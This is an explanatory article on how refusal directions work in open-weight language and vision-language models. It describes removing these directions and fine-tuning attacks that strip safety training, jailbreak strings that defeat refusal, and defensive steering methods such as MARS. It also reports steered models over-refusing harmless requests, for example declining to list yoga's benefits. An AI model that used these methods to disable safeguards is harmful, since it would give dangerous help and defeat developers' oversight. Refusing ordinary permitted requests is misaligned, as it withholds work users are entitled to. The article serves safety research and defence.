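# Dual-use risk of concept directions in open-weight vision-language models

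## Open-weight vision-language models, refusals and concept directions

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many papers call VLMs multimodal large language models. People use them to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about images. Some VLMs are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the learned parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models.

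Most VLMs refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Researchers have found that refusing corresponds, at least in part, to a direction in the numbers a model computes internally. Strengthening that direction makes the model refuse more often. Anyone who has the weights can also remove or reverse the direction, which makes the model refuse less often.

### How a vision-language model answers a question about an image

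A typical VLM has three parts, according to *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projection module (or projector) converts those lists into a form the language model can process, and a large language model does the reasoning and writes the answer. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes an open VLM with this design that uses Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as its language model.

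Take a photograph of a dog on grass, with the question "What animal is this?" The encoder divides the photograph into small square patches and computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each patch. The projector maps each of these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The question goes through a simpler process: software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The image vectors and the text vectors then enter the language model as a single sequence, and the model handles the image part as if it were more text. In the notation of Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, slightly simplified, the probability of an answer *a* is

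p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

where *x* is the image, *q* the question, *E* the encoder, *P* the projector, *emb* the language model's table of token vectors and *f* the language model itself. The semicolon joins the two sequences. The language model passes the joined sequence through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the vectors, and produces its answer one token at a time: "dog".

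Lee and colleagues connected a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion, through a projector of about 50 million, and trained only the projector. On MMMU-Pro, a test of image-based questions from many academic subjects, the combined system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. A language model can therefore gain useful vision without any change to its own parameters, and it keeps whatever behaviours it had before.

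LLaVA, an early open VLM that many later ones imitate, was built in a similar way. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), its developers first trained only the projector, using images with captions, and then updated some of the language model's parameters. Lee and colleagues note that developers of most current VLMs go further and update the encoder and the language model together on images and text. This can change the language model's behavior more.

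### Where refusals come from

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, usually because safety training taught it to. The most common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop in which human evaluators rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. Developers also use adversarial training, writing attacks meant to draw out harmful answers and then training the model to resist them. Neither method is fully reliable, because human ratings are inconsistent and attackers keep devising new attacks. According to figures AI developers reported up to mid-2025, attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

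Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also cause over-refusal, where it declines harmless ones such as a question about how to store kitchen knives. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) defines the ideal model as one that refuses every unsafe query and no safe one. Counting only refusals of harmful requests is therefore a poor measure of safety, since a model that declined everything would score perfectly.

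VLMs inherit most of their refusals from the language model inside them. According to D'Incà and colleagues, developers do little safety training on combined images and text because unsafe examples of this kind are much harder to collect than unsafe text. Refusals can carry over to images because the language model receives an image as a series of vectors alongside the words, and the layers that learned to decline written requests process both. VLMs also inherit the language model's weaknesses this way. D'Incà and colleagues note that attacks that work on language models also work on VLMs, and that the complexity of images weakens the safeguards further.

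Researchers have begun to build safety datasets that combine images and text, so a VLM's refusals need not all be inherited from its language model. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) pairs a fixed text query with two images, chosen so that one combination is safe and the other is not. For example, "How do I open this?" is harmless with a photograph of a jam jar, but less so with one of a neighbour's front door. A model trained only on text has had no practice using the image to tell such cases apart. In the reported experiments, training on the dataset improved the balance between safety and over-refusal in three kinds of VLM.

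### What changes when the weights are public

When a company hosts a model on its own servers, safety training is only one layer of protection. The company can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse, close malicious users' accounts and withdraw a faulty version. These additional measures all depend on controlling the machine that runs the model.

Publishing the weights ends that control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, conclude that safety training is then the only mitigation that still applies. They also stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety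 Report 2026* notes that a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

Users can also undo the model's safety training, because its effects are stored in parameters they now hold. One way is a fine-tuning attack, which trains the released model further on chosen examples so that it stops refusing. Another is direction removal, which deletes the part of the model's internal signal associated with refusing. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive such changes. Tse and colleagues judge that existing off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of possible modifications. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, also treats safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove.

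Tse and colleagues observe that one capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which people with no technical knowledge can then download. Smaller models don't take substantial computing power or expertise to run and retrain, but the very largest still do, so for those the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can adapt an open model to languages that commercial developers neglect, hospitals can run it without sending patient records to another company, and outsiders can check a developer's claims. Much research on how models work internally, including research on making refusals more reliable, also requires direct access to the parameters. Developers can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues report that the developer of GLM-5.3 first had vetted security partners evaluate the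 model, then broadened access, and held back the full weights until the safety evaluations were complete.

### Activations, concept directions and steering

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of its input. Every patch of the dog photograph and every token of the question has an activation at every layer. An activation typically contains thousands of numbers and can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

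A concept direction is a vector in that space along which the presence of a concept varies. If activations from pictures of dogs tend to lie further along some vector than activations from other pictures, that vector is a "dog" direction. Researchers can estimate one by comparing the activations for two contrasting sets of inputs, or by training a simple classifier to tell the sets apart. The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces it through work on concepts such as sentiment, truthfulness and political ideology. The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) cites the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

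The refusal direction is the concept direction that separates inputs the model refuses from inputs it answers. Unlike a "dog" direction, it tracks what the model does with a request as well as what the request contains.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by shifting its activations along a concept direction while it runs, leaving its parameters unchanged. Lee and colleagues added a "cat" direction to their dog photographs at the patches showing the dog. In at least 22 of 24 trials, the model's score for the word "cat" overtook its score for "dog", and the written answers changed to match. Other information about the image was largely preserved, and the model still gave the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases. A random direction of the same strength changed the outcome in at most one trial. Adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question instead of the image did not change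 the outcome in any trial.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on three smaller VLMs, which answered the same questions correctly, but could change the answer in at most 1 of 12 cases at any strength. Even in the large model, a "cat" direction calculated as the difference between average cat and average dog activations had almost no effect. The direction that worked came from measuring how the final score for the word "cat" responds to small changes in the activations. So a model can recognise a concept correctly even when a particular direction for it gives little or no control over the answer. The smaller models differed from the large one in family and training as well as size, and Lee and colleagues make no claim about which difference mattered.

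The same study compared how one model represents images and text. At the entrance to the language model, the average image vector and the average text vector were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 (1 means the same direction). By the last layer, the similarity had risen to 0.91. This increase makes it plausible that a direction learned from written requests also affects requests with pictures. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison uses averages from a single model and doesn't involve refusal.

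### Sparse autoencoders and concept maps

Finding directions one at a time requires knowing in advance which concepts to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions:

v ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here *v* is the activation, *b* a constant vector, each *d* a learned direction and each *a* the amount of that direction present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the amounts at zero. For a picture of a desk, the few amounts above zero might belong to directions for "laptop", "pencil" and "wood". The directions have no names at first, so researchers interpret each one by examining the examples and behaviour associated with it, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains. If the pictures that activate a direction most strongly all show parrots, researchers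 label it "parrot".

A concept map is a published collection of such directions, each labeled with the concept it stands for. Like a book's index, it lets a reader look up "parrot" and find the direction that represents parrots in the model.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a vision encoder used in LLaVA. Single units of the original encoder responded to unrelated things, such as cellphones and rulers, but the directions the autoencoders learned were far more specific. When the researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a short love poem and turned up the "pencil" direction, LLaVA wrote about pencils. When they turned down the "laptop" direction, it left the laptop out of its description of a desk but still mentioned the pencil holder. They made both changes in the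 vision encoder and did not alter the language model.

Such a map is incomplete. When Pach and colleagues allowed only one direction per activation, the reconstruction captured 31.3% of the variation in the original. With 50 directions, it captured 74.9%. Stricter limits gave cleaner concepts but less accurate reconstructions, so anyone who publishes a map has to balance the two.

### Dual use and marginal risk

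A tool or finding is dual-use when the same features serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and concept directions fit this description closely. Pach and colleagues suggest suppressing undesired concepts in the vision encoder, before they reach the language model, to filter harmful content. But steering can induce a behaviour by adding a direction or suppress it by subtracting that direction, and the same arithmetic applies to refusing a dangerous request as to talking about pencils.

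Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Tse and colleagues reason that an open model adds little marginal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but they find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases, even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

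The risk of a concept map of an open-weight VLM should be judged by what the map adds for a person who already has the weights and the published methods for altering them. If that person can easily fine-tune the model to stop it refusing, a map may add little. It adds more if it saves them effort or gives them control that fine-tuning does not. The risk therefore depends on whether people can use the directions from safety research to undermine safety, how removing a direction compares with a fine-tuning attack in cost, effectiveness and damage to the model, and whether publishing concept maps makes misuse easier than it already is.

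## Why the same direction can strengthen or remove refusal

The calculations that strengthen and remove refusal use the same vector, but they change a model's activations in different ways.

### The direction and the two operations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, define the refusal direction as the difference between two averages. They run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

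r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The vector *r* points from the average harmless activation towards the average harmful one. Dividing *r* by its own length gives a unit vector *u*, which has the same direction and a length of 1. The refusal component of any activation *x* is then a single number:

c = u · x

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and summing the results. A large *c* means the activation lies far along the refusal direction.

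Steering adds a multiple of the direction, where α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts:

x′ = x + αu

Direction removal subtracts exactly the amount that is present:

x′ = x − (u · x)u

This brings the refusal component to zero and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. Mathematicians call the operation a projection.

A toy model with two numbers per activation shows how removing the refusal direction differs from adding it. In this example, the refusal direction is *u* = (0.6, 0.8), and a harmful request produces the activation (2, 1). Its refusal component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removal subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose refusal component is 0. Adding the direction once gives (2.6, 1.8), whose refusal component is 3. The table also includes a harmless request with the activation (1, −0.5).

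| Request | Original | After removal | After adding the direction once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 1), component 2 | (0.8, −0.6), component 0 | (2.6, 1.8), component 3 |
| Harmless | (1, −0.5), component 0.2 | (0.88, −0.66), component 0 | (1.6, 0.3), component 1.2 |

Suppose the toy model refuses whenever the component exceeds 1. Before any change, it correctly refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. Removing the direction makes it answer both, and adding the direction makes it refuse both.

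Addition moves every activation by the same distance, whatever the request, while removal moves each activation by the size of its own refusal component. Removal therefore changes the activation for the harmful request a lot and the activation for the harmless one hardly at all. Activations in real models have far more dimensions, and there is no single fixed threshold, but both formulas work the same way.

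### The experiment on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues computed one refusal direction for each of 13 open-weight chat models and tested the effects of removing and adding it. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction removed, they refused less often and wrote unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, the models refused those too. One Gemma model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined, saying yoga could be dangerous.

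Removing the direction tests whether a model needs it to refuse, while adding it tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal. If only addition worked, the direction might be triggering refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Arditi and colleagues also show that permanently changing the weights can produce exactly the same result as removing the direction while the model runs. The altered model then needs no special software.

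The study describes itself as an existence proof and says that better ways of finding the direction probably exist. It also says that the direction's meaning remains unclear, since a vector computed from harmful and harmless requests might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal. All 13 models handle only text, and the largest is about a tenth of the size of GLM-5.2, the language model that Lee and colleagues fitted with vision.

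*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports tests of both uses of one direction, involving models trained to resist jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around safety training. In two sizes of Qwen3, adding the direction to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks. Subtracting it from the specially trained model undid the defence, and the researchers read the answers to confirm that they contained the harmful material. The result was less clear for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Adding the direction led it to refuse 53% of jailbreaks, but the results for subtraction did not pass the researchers' inspection.

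### One direction or several

Later studies questioned the word "single" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of taking the difference between averages. They looked for vectors that cause refusals when added, stop refusals when removed, and leave answers to harmless requests alone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every vector of the form

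r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the *b* vectors are at right angles to one another and each λ is zero or positive, with at least one above zero. Any mixture of the *b* vectors then also works as a refusal direction. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although a growing share of the vectors in a cone worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger models held up better at higher dimensions.

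Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken another at right angles to it in later layers. The removal leaves the component along the other direction unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers recombine the activations. They therefore set a stricter test for separate mechanisms, which two directions pass only if removing either one leaves the activations as aligned with the other as before at every layer examined. Several refusal directions passed, though each additional one was less effective alone. In a small Gemma model, removing several together stopped more refusals than removing one, which suggests that the directions correspond to partly separate mechanisms.

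Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included crime, hate speech, questions with missing information, and questions that treat the model as a person with a body. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 in the Gemma model, and some pairs were almost at right angles. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise separates a direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge from one for refusals on safety grounds. Adding either direction generally raised the refusal rate, most strongly in the Llama models.

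Joad and colleagues' 11 refusal directions have different angles, but adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every type. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. For example, those from crime and hate-speech requests produced moral objections or disclaimers, while those from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. The researchers looked for an explanation with sparse autoencoders and found a small core of learned directions that many categories shared, and a larger set specific to particular topics or styles. Each category's refusal direction would then be a different mixture containing much of the same core.

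Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control a behaviour reliably. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can both induce and suppress it, where using fewer weakens control and using more adds little. They counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent and changed in the intended way. A single direction was enough to control safety refusals in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the Qwen model, three ways of computing directions gave comparable control.

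However, when the researchers instructed a model to refuse everything and then asked it ordinary questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion, even five directions did not reliably control its refusals.

These findings are compatible if any one of many directions is enough to control safety refusals. For misuse, it matters most that one is enough, because a person who wants a model to answer harmful requests doesn't have to map the whole cone or every category of refusal if a single direction covers the requests they care about. Several refusal mechanisms would protect a model only if it still refused harmful requests after losing one of them.

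### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues were unsure what the direction means, which led to another line of work. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed one direction from whether requests were harmful and another from whether the model refused them. The two are easy to confuse because models refuse most harmful requests, so the researchers looked especially closely at harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

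Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In a Llama 3 model, the harmfulness direction did so in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues built a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After a request such as how to kill the lights in a room, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When they subtracted the refusal direction from harmful requests, the model still classed them as harmful.

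Removing refusal therefore need not remove a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The toy model above cannot separate this ability from refusal because it has only one component and one threshold. In the models Zhao and colleagues studied, the activations can still contain information about harm when the model answers a harmful request. When the models wrongly refused harmless requests, the activations resembled those for other harmless requests. A developer could use this information to correct both kinds of mistake, but anyone who controls the model can ignore it.

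### The effect of written reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text can affect whether they refuse. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They gave it 100 harmful instructions that it normally refused and subtracted the refusal direction under several conditions.

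| Condition | Harmful instructions answered |
|---|---|
| No steering, original reasoning | 0% |
| Steering, original reasoning kept fixed | 39% |
| Steering, no written reasoning | 70% |
| Steering, reasoning written anew under steering | 94% |
| No steering, reasoning taken from the steered run | 48% |

Keeping the original reasoning in place counteracted much of the steering. This is plausible because a model's own reasoning is part of its input, and the researchers noticed that the original reasoning tended to stress ethical grounds for refusing. In the last row, reasoning written under steering had the opposite effect and led the unsteered model to answer almost half of the instructions.

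So refusal depends partly on the reasoning text, and tests that steer the model with its reasoning fixed underestimate what someone could do by steering the reasoning too. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the ethical passages caused the refusals, and they studied only one model. They also show how much refusal rates depend on the counting method. In 50 responses that they labelled by hand, searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" found only 36% of the refusals. They instead used a trained classifier, which agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time.

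### Why strengthening refusal takes more precision

A defender and a person removing refusals use the same direction for different goals. The defender wants the model to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, so a change that increases refusal equally for both creates over-refusal. The person removing refusals wants answers to harmful requests, so a change that also stops the model from refusing harmless ones is no problem for them and may even be welcome. Joad and colleagues found that removing the safety direction brought over-refusal close to zero. A user who is tired of needless refusals could therefore make the same change to a model as one who wants help with a crime.

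The toy model shows why a defender who adds the refusal direction to every request can make the model refuse harmless requests too. In this example, a disguised harmful request has a refusal component of 0.5, and the harmless question about killing the lights has one of 0.7 because it contains an alarming word. Both are below the threshold of 1, so the model answers both. Adding 0.6 raises them to 1.1 and 1.3, so the model refuses both. No other strength would make it refuse only the harmful request, because adding the same amount to both always leaves the harmless one higher. Removing the direction brings both components to 0, so the model answers both requests, which is all that someone removing refusals wants.

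Disguised requests can have a low refusal component. Arditi and colleagues took a string of characters known to defeat refusals in one small Qwen model and appended it to 128 harmful requests. The activations' alignment with the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings had no such effect. This was one string in one model, but defenders most need extra refusals for disguised requests like these, and plain addition is least able to target them.

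Joad and colleagues measured the trade-off on 200 requests, half of which called for refusal and half for an answer. They chose the requests so that the unsteered model handled half of each group correctly, then added each of the 11 directions at high strength. Most steered versions refused over 90% of the requests that called for refusal, but over-refusal rose about as much. Overall accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% in all three models, compared with 50% at the start, because the new mistakes roughly cancelled out the improvements. The test contains a far larger share of difficult cases than everyday use would, and the strengths used were close to those that produced the maximum effect. Still, refusals and over-refusals rose together as the researchers increased the strength step by step.

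*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several more selective defenses, including one that steers only when the activations match a pattern typical of harmful requests, one that adjusts the strength to how harmful a request appears, and one that learns to steer under a mathematical constraint meant to leave harmless requests unaffected. Because these methods don't add the same amount to every request, they can in principle avoid the problem in the toy example, but they depend on how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

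In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested these three methods and one that steers every input. They collected 400 cases in which an open model had given harmful help, 50 for each of eight models, and ran their main experiments on four of the models. For each case they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours. Half of the neighbours kept the structure of the original request, and the other half reused its alarming words in an innocent context. A good repair should make the model refuse the original and its variants but answer the neighbours.

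In the experiments, steering that corrected the harmful variants well could also make the model refuse many harmless neighbours. This happened even when scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. A developer who checked only general ability and whether the model refused harmful requests could therefore miss the unnecessary refusals.

A better detector would help the defender, although someone removing a refusal direction does not need one. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Depending on the model, it classed 78.5% to 100% of wrongly refused harmless requests as harmless. When attackers had reworded harmful requests in persuasive language, however, it recognised only 41.6% to 75% of them as harmful. The persuasive wording sometimes changed the model's internal representation of harm as well as its refusal.

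This asymmetry depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts a model can run a selective method and improve it over time, whereas a person with the weights can leave it out. The asymmetry also may not hold for every model, because developers can try to train refusals that are hidden from this kind of search or spread over many directions.

### Damage to the model and refusals that remain

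The person removing refusals, however, needs the model to keep working. Deleting part of every activation could damage much more than refusal, so Arditi and colleagues tested the modified models on general knowledge, science and school mathematics. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. These small changes are consistent with the toy example, where removing the direction hardly moved the harmless request.

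Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, did fall in the same five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Some of the drop may therefore come from removing refusal rather than from general damage to the models.

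In seven newer models, Wollschläger and colleagues found larger losses on TruthfulQA, of 3.0 to 8.3 points, after removing directions computed as differences between averages. Many directions computed this way, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, had side effects too large for removal to be useful. Removing directions found by optimisation instead made the TruthfulQA loss 40% smaller on average. The objection is therefore strongest for badly chosen directions and weakens as methods improve. Wang and colleagues found that removing one direction was enough to suppress the Qwen model's safety refusals, and that its answers became less coherent once they removed three or more.

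A second objection is that other refusal mechanisms remain after someone removes one direction. Joad and colleagues found evidence for this when they removed a direction derived from safety refusals. The models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the four categories unrelated to safety, but refusing those requests offers little protection against misuse.

On a pooled test of requests that the models had originally refused, directions computed from single categories ended far fewer refusals than a direction computed from all 11 categories together. The safety direction ended only 1.8% to 14.1% of the refusals, depending on the model, while the combined direction ended 69.5% to 87.1%. The safety direction's result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that refusals of safety-related requests collapsed. Refusals that survive the removal of a narrow direction may thus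 disappear when a broader one is removed.

Arditi and colleagues also found that removing the direction only partly removed refusal in some tests. They gave altered models 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Three Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 4.4% to 22.6% of the requests with the prompt and 61.0% to 79.9% without it. The Qwen models showed no comparable difference and answered about three quarters or more in both cases. The Llama 2 results show that a system prompt can preserve some refusals after the direction is removed, but whoever runs the model chooses the prompt and can repeat a failed request as often as they like.

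## Experiments on refusal in vision-language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from text-only models. Since late 2025, several teams have steered refusal in VLMs, mostly to increase it. Fewer have tried to reduce it, and some of those studies used harmless questions instead of dangerous ones.

### From written requests to images

D'Incà and colleagues computed refusal directions from text alone, again as a difference between averages, to find out whether they also work on images. They then steered along these directions while three VLMs of 4 to 8 billion parameters wrote captions for safe and unsafe images. Instead of adding the same amount every time, they enlarged the refusal component that was already there:

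x′ = x + α(u · x)u

A positive component pushes the model towards refusing, and a negative one towards answering. The method should therefore strengthen the model's existing tendency to refuse or answer.

The directions carried over to images, although the researchers had used none to compute them. At the vast majority of layers, the steered models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. But they also refused many safe images. In the most extreme case, steering at one layer of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of safe queries. Stronger steering generally increased both refusals of unsafe images and over-refusal, and the models' MMMU-Pro scores fell.

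### Why images lean towards refusal

D'Incà and colleagues traced the over-refusal to where image activations lie. In Gemma 3, the activations for both safe and unsafe images had a large refusal component, which receiving any image seemed to raise. In all three models, the refusal direction barely separated safe images from unsafe ones.

This visual offset can make a model refuse harmless images when steering multiplies it. Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of safe images. Suppose that any image adds 2 to the refusal component, and that a model refuses when the component exceeds 3.2. If a harmless image has a total component of 1.7 and an unsafe one has 3, the model describes both. Doubling the components to 3.4 and 6 makes the model refuse both.

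Subtracting the shared 2 first leaves −0.3 for the harmless image and 1 for the unsafe one. A method that pushes only when this remainder is positive might raise the unsafe image from 3 to 4 and leave the harmless one at 1.7, so the model would refuse only the unsafe image.

D'Incà and colleagues' method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), follows this logic. To estimate the shared part, they showed each model images in random colours, which provide visual input without depicting anything, and averaged the activations. If *m* is this average, the steering becomes

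x′ = x + α max(0, u · (x − m))u

MARS applies no shift to inputs that look safe after the subtraction. For other inputs, it sets α so that the length of the shift equals the distance from the activation to the average activation for accepted text or for refused text, whichever is nearer. This is meant to keep the shifted activation where the model's activations normally lie.

The subtraction mattered most in Molmo2, an open VLM that also handles video. The steered model refused 99.2% of safe images without it and 7.3% with it. In InternVL 3.5 the figures were 63.9% and 10.3%. The study gives no corresponding figure for the Gemma 3 layer with 96.4% over-refusal, so the effect of subtraction there is unknown. In Qwen3-VL the subtraction reduced refusals of safe images from 14.8% to 2.2%, but also reduced refusals of unsafe ones from 97.9% to 78.5%.

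### How much MARS raised refusal

The main experiments covered five VLMs of 4 to 9 billion parameters. For the video test, D'Incà and colleagues used a benchmark that pairs unsafe videos with requests that sound harmless.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Video jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | not tested |
| Molmo2 | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
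| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

Steering raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on video jailbreaks by 59.4 percentage points, even though the direction came from written requests. One video shows someone holding a cat in a pool of water. When asked how to replicate this, Molmo2 gave instructions without steering, but with steering it said the video showed mistreatment and declined.

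InternVL 3.5 gained only 7.2 points on the same test and still failed to refuse almost nine in ten attacks. A rival method that trains a classifier on unsafe multimodal examples raised the model's refusal rate to 76.9%, so the model is capable of refusing more of them. The text direction worked well on still images in the same model, so success with images does not guarantee success with video.

MARS left scores on MMMU and MMMU-Pro almost unchanged for four of the models. But Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its correct answers on MMMU (from 50.8% to 38.2%) and nearly a third on MMMU-Pro (from 35.6% to 24.5%). The paper nevertheless describes this as modest over-refusal.

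Even a model with weak safety training may contain a usable direction. LLaVA 1.5, an older VLM, refused only 33% of the harmful written requests that D'Incà and colleagues used to compute its direction. Steering along that direction still raised its refusal rate by 28.1 points on unsafe images and by 32.1 points on an image-based jailbreak test.

The same jailbreak test suggests that searching for stock phrases can overcount refusals as well as miss them. D'Incà and colleagues counted refusals this way and also used a separate classifier to judge whether each response was safe. For InternVL 3.5 under MARS, 88.3% of responses contained a refusal phrase, but the classifier judged only 79.8% safe. At least 8.5% of responses therefore contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe. Either the classifier misjudged these or the model apologised and then helped anyway.

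*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether a rise in refusals was specific to the chosen direction. It was in 13 of 15 combinations of model and layer, or 11 after correction for multiple comparisons. The auditors first identified refusals with a phrase search, then had a language model re-score the responses. Re-scoring changed the size of the effect, but refusals still rose, and the rise was still specific to the direction. Refusal percentages are therefore hard to compare between studies that count refusals differently, even when the studies agree on whether refusals rose or fell.

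D'Incà and colleagues acknowledge that their work is dual-use, since someone who understands the method could steer activations towards acceptance regardless of safety. They did not test this. Their results show that a text-derived direction can raise refusals of images, so removing the same direction could plausibly lower them.

### Refusing by topic and by estimated risk

Other teams have tried to make steering more selective. One difficulty is that people disagree about what a model should refuse. Questions about trading bitcoin, for instance, may be acceptable only where trading is legal. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a way for an operator to choose which topics a VLM refuses. They train a small additional network to adjust the VLM's activations only for forbidden topics. The VLM's own parameters stay fixed.

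The researchers tested this on four older open VLMs of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using school and university subjects. In one test, the model had to answer biology questions and decline questions on subjects outside the permitted scope. Human evaluators counted the refusals. With the added network, the models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of out-of-scope questions and at most 10.5% of permitted ones. When the models were only told what to refuse, they refused at most 28.5% of out-of-scope questions. After fine-tuning on the same small set of examples, they refused between 7.5% and 100%, depending on the model and subject.

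Much of the selectivity came from a part of the training that kept the adjustments for permitted and forbidden questions at right angles to each other. When Yang, Liu and colleagues left this part out for one LLaVA model, the model also refused 80.5% to 100% of the permitted questions. All the questions were harmless, so the experiment shows that an operator can make a model refuse questions on a chosen topic, but not that the method can detect dangerous questions.

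Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, studied why VLMs fail to recognise danger in images. They asked LLaVA 1.5 "How can I make the item in the image?" with pictures of ordinary objects such as chairs and of dangerous ones such as explosives. The model gave little attention to the part of the image that showed the object, and its activations for the two kinds of picture were hard to tell apart. Adding a short written description of the image increased the model's attention to the object and the separation between the activations. That separation shrank when the researchers removed the picture and kept the description, so the description was not a full substitute for the image.

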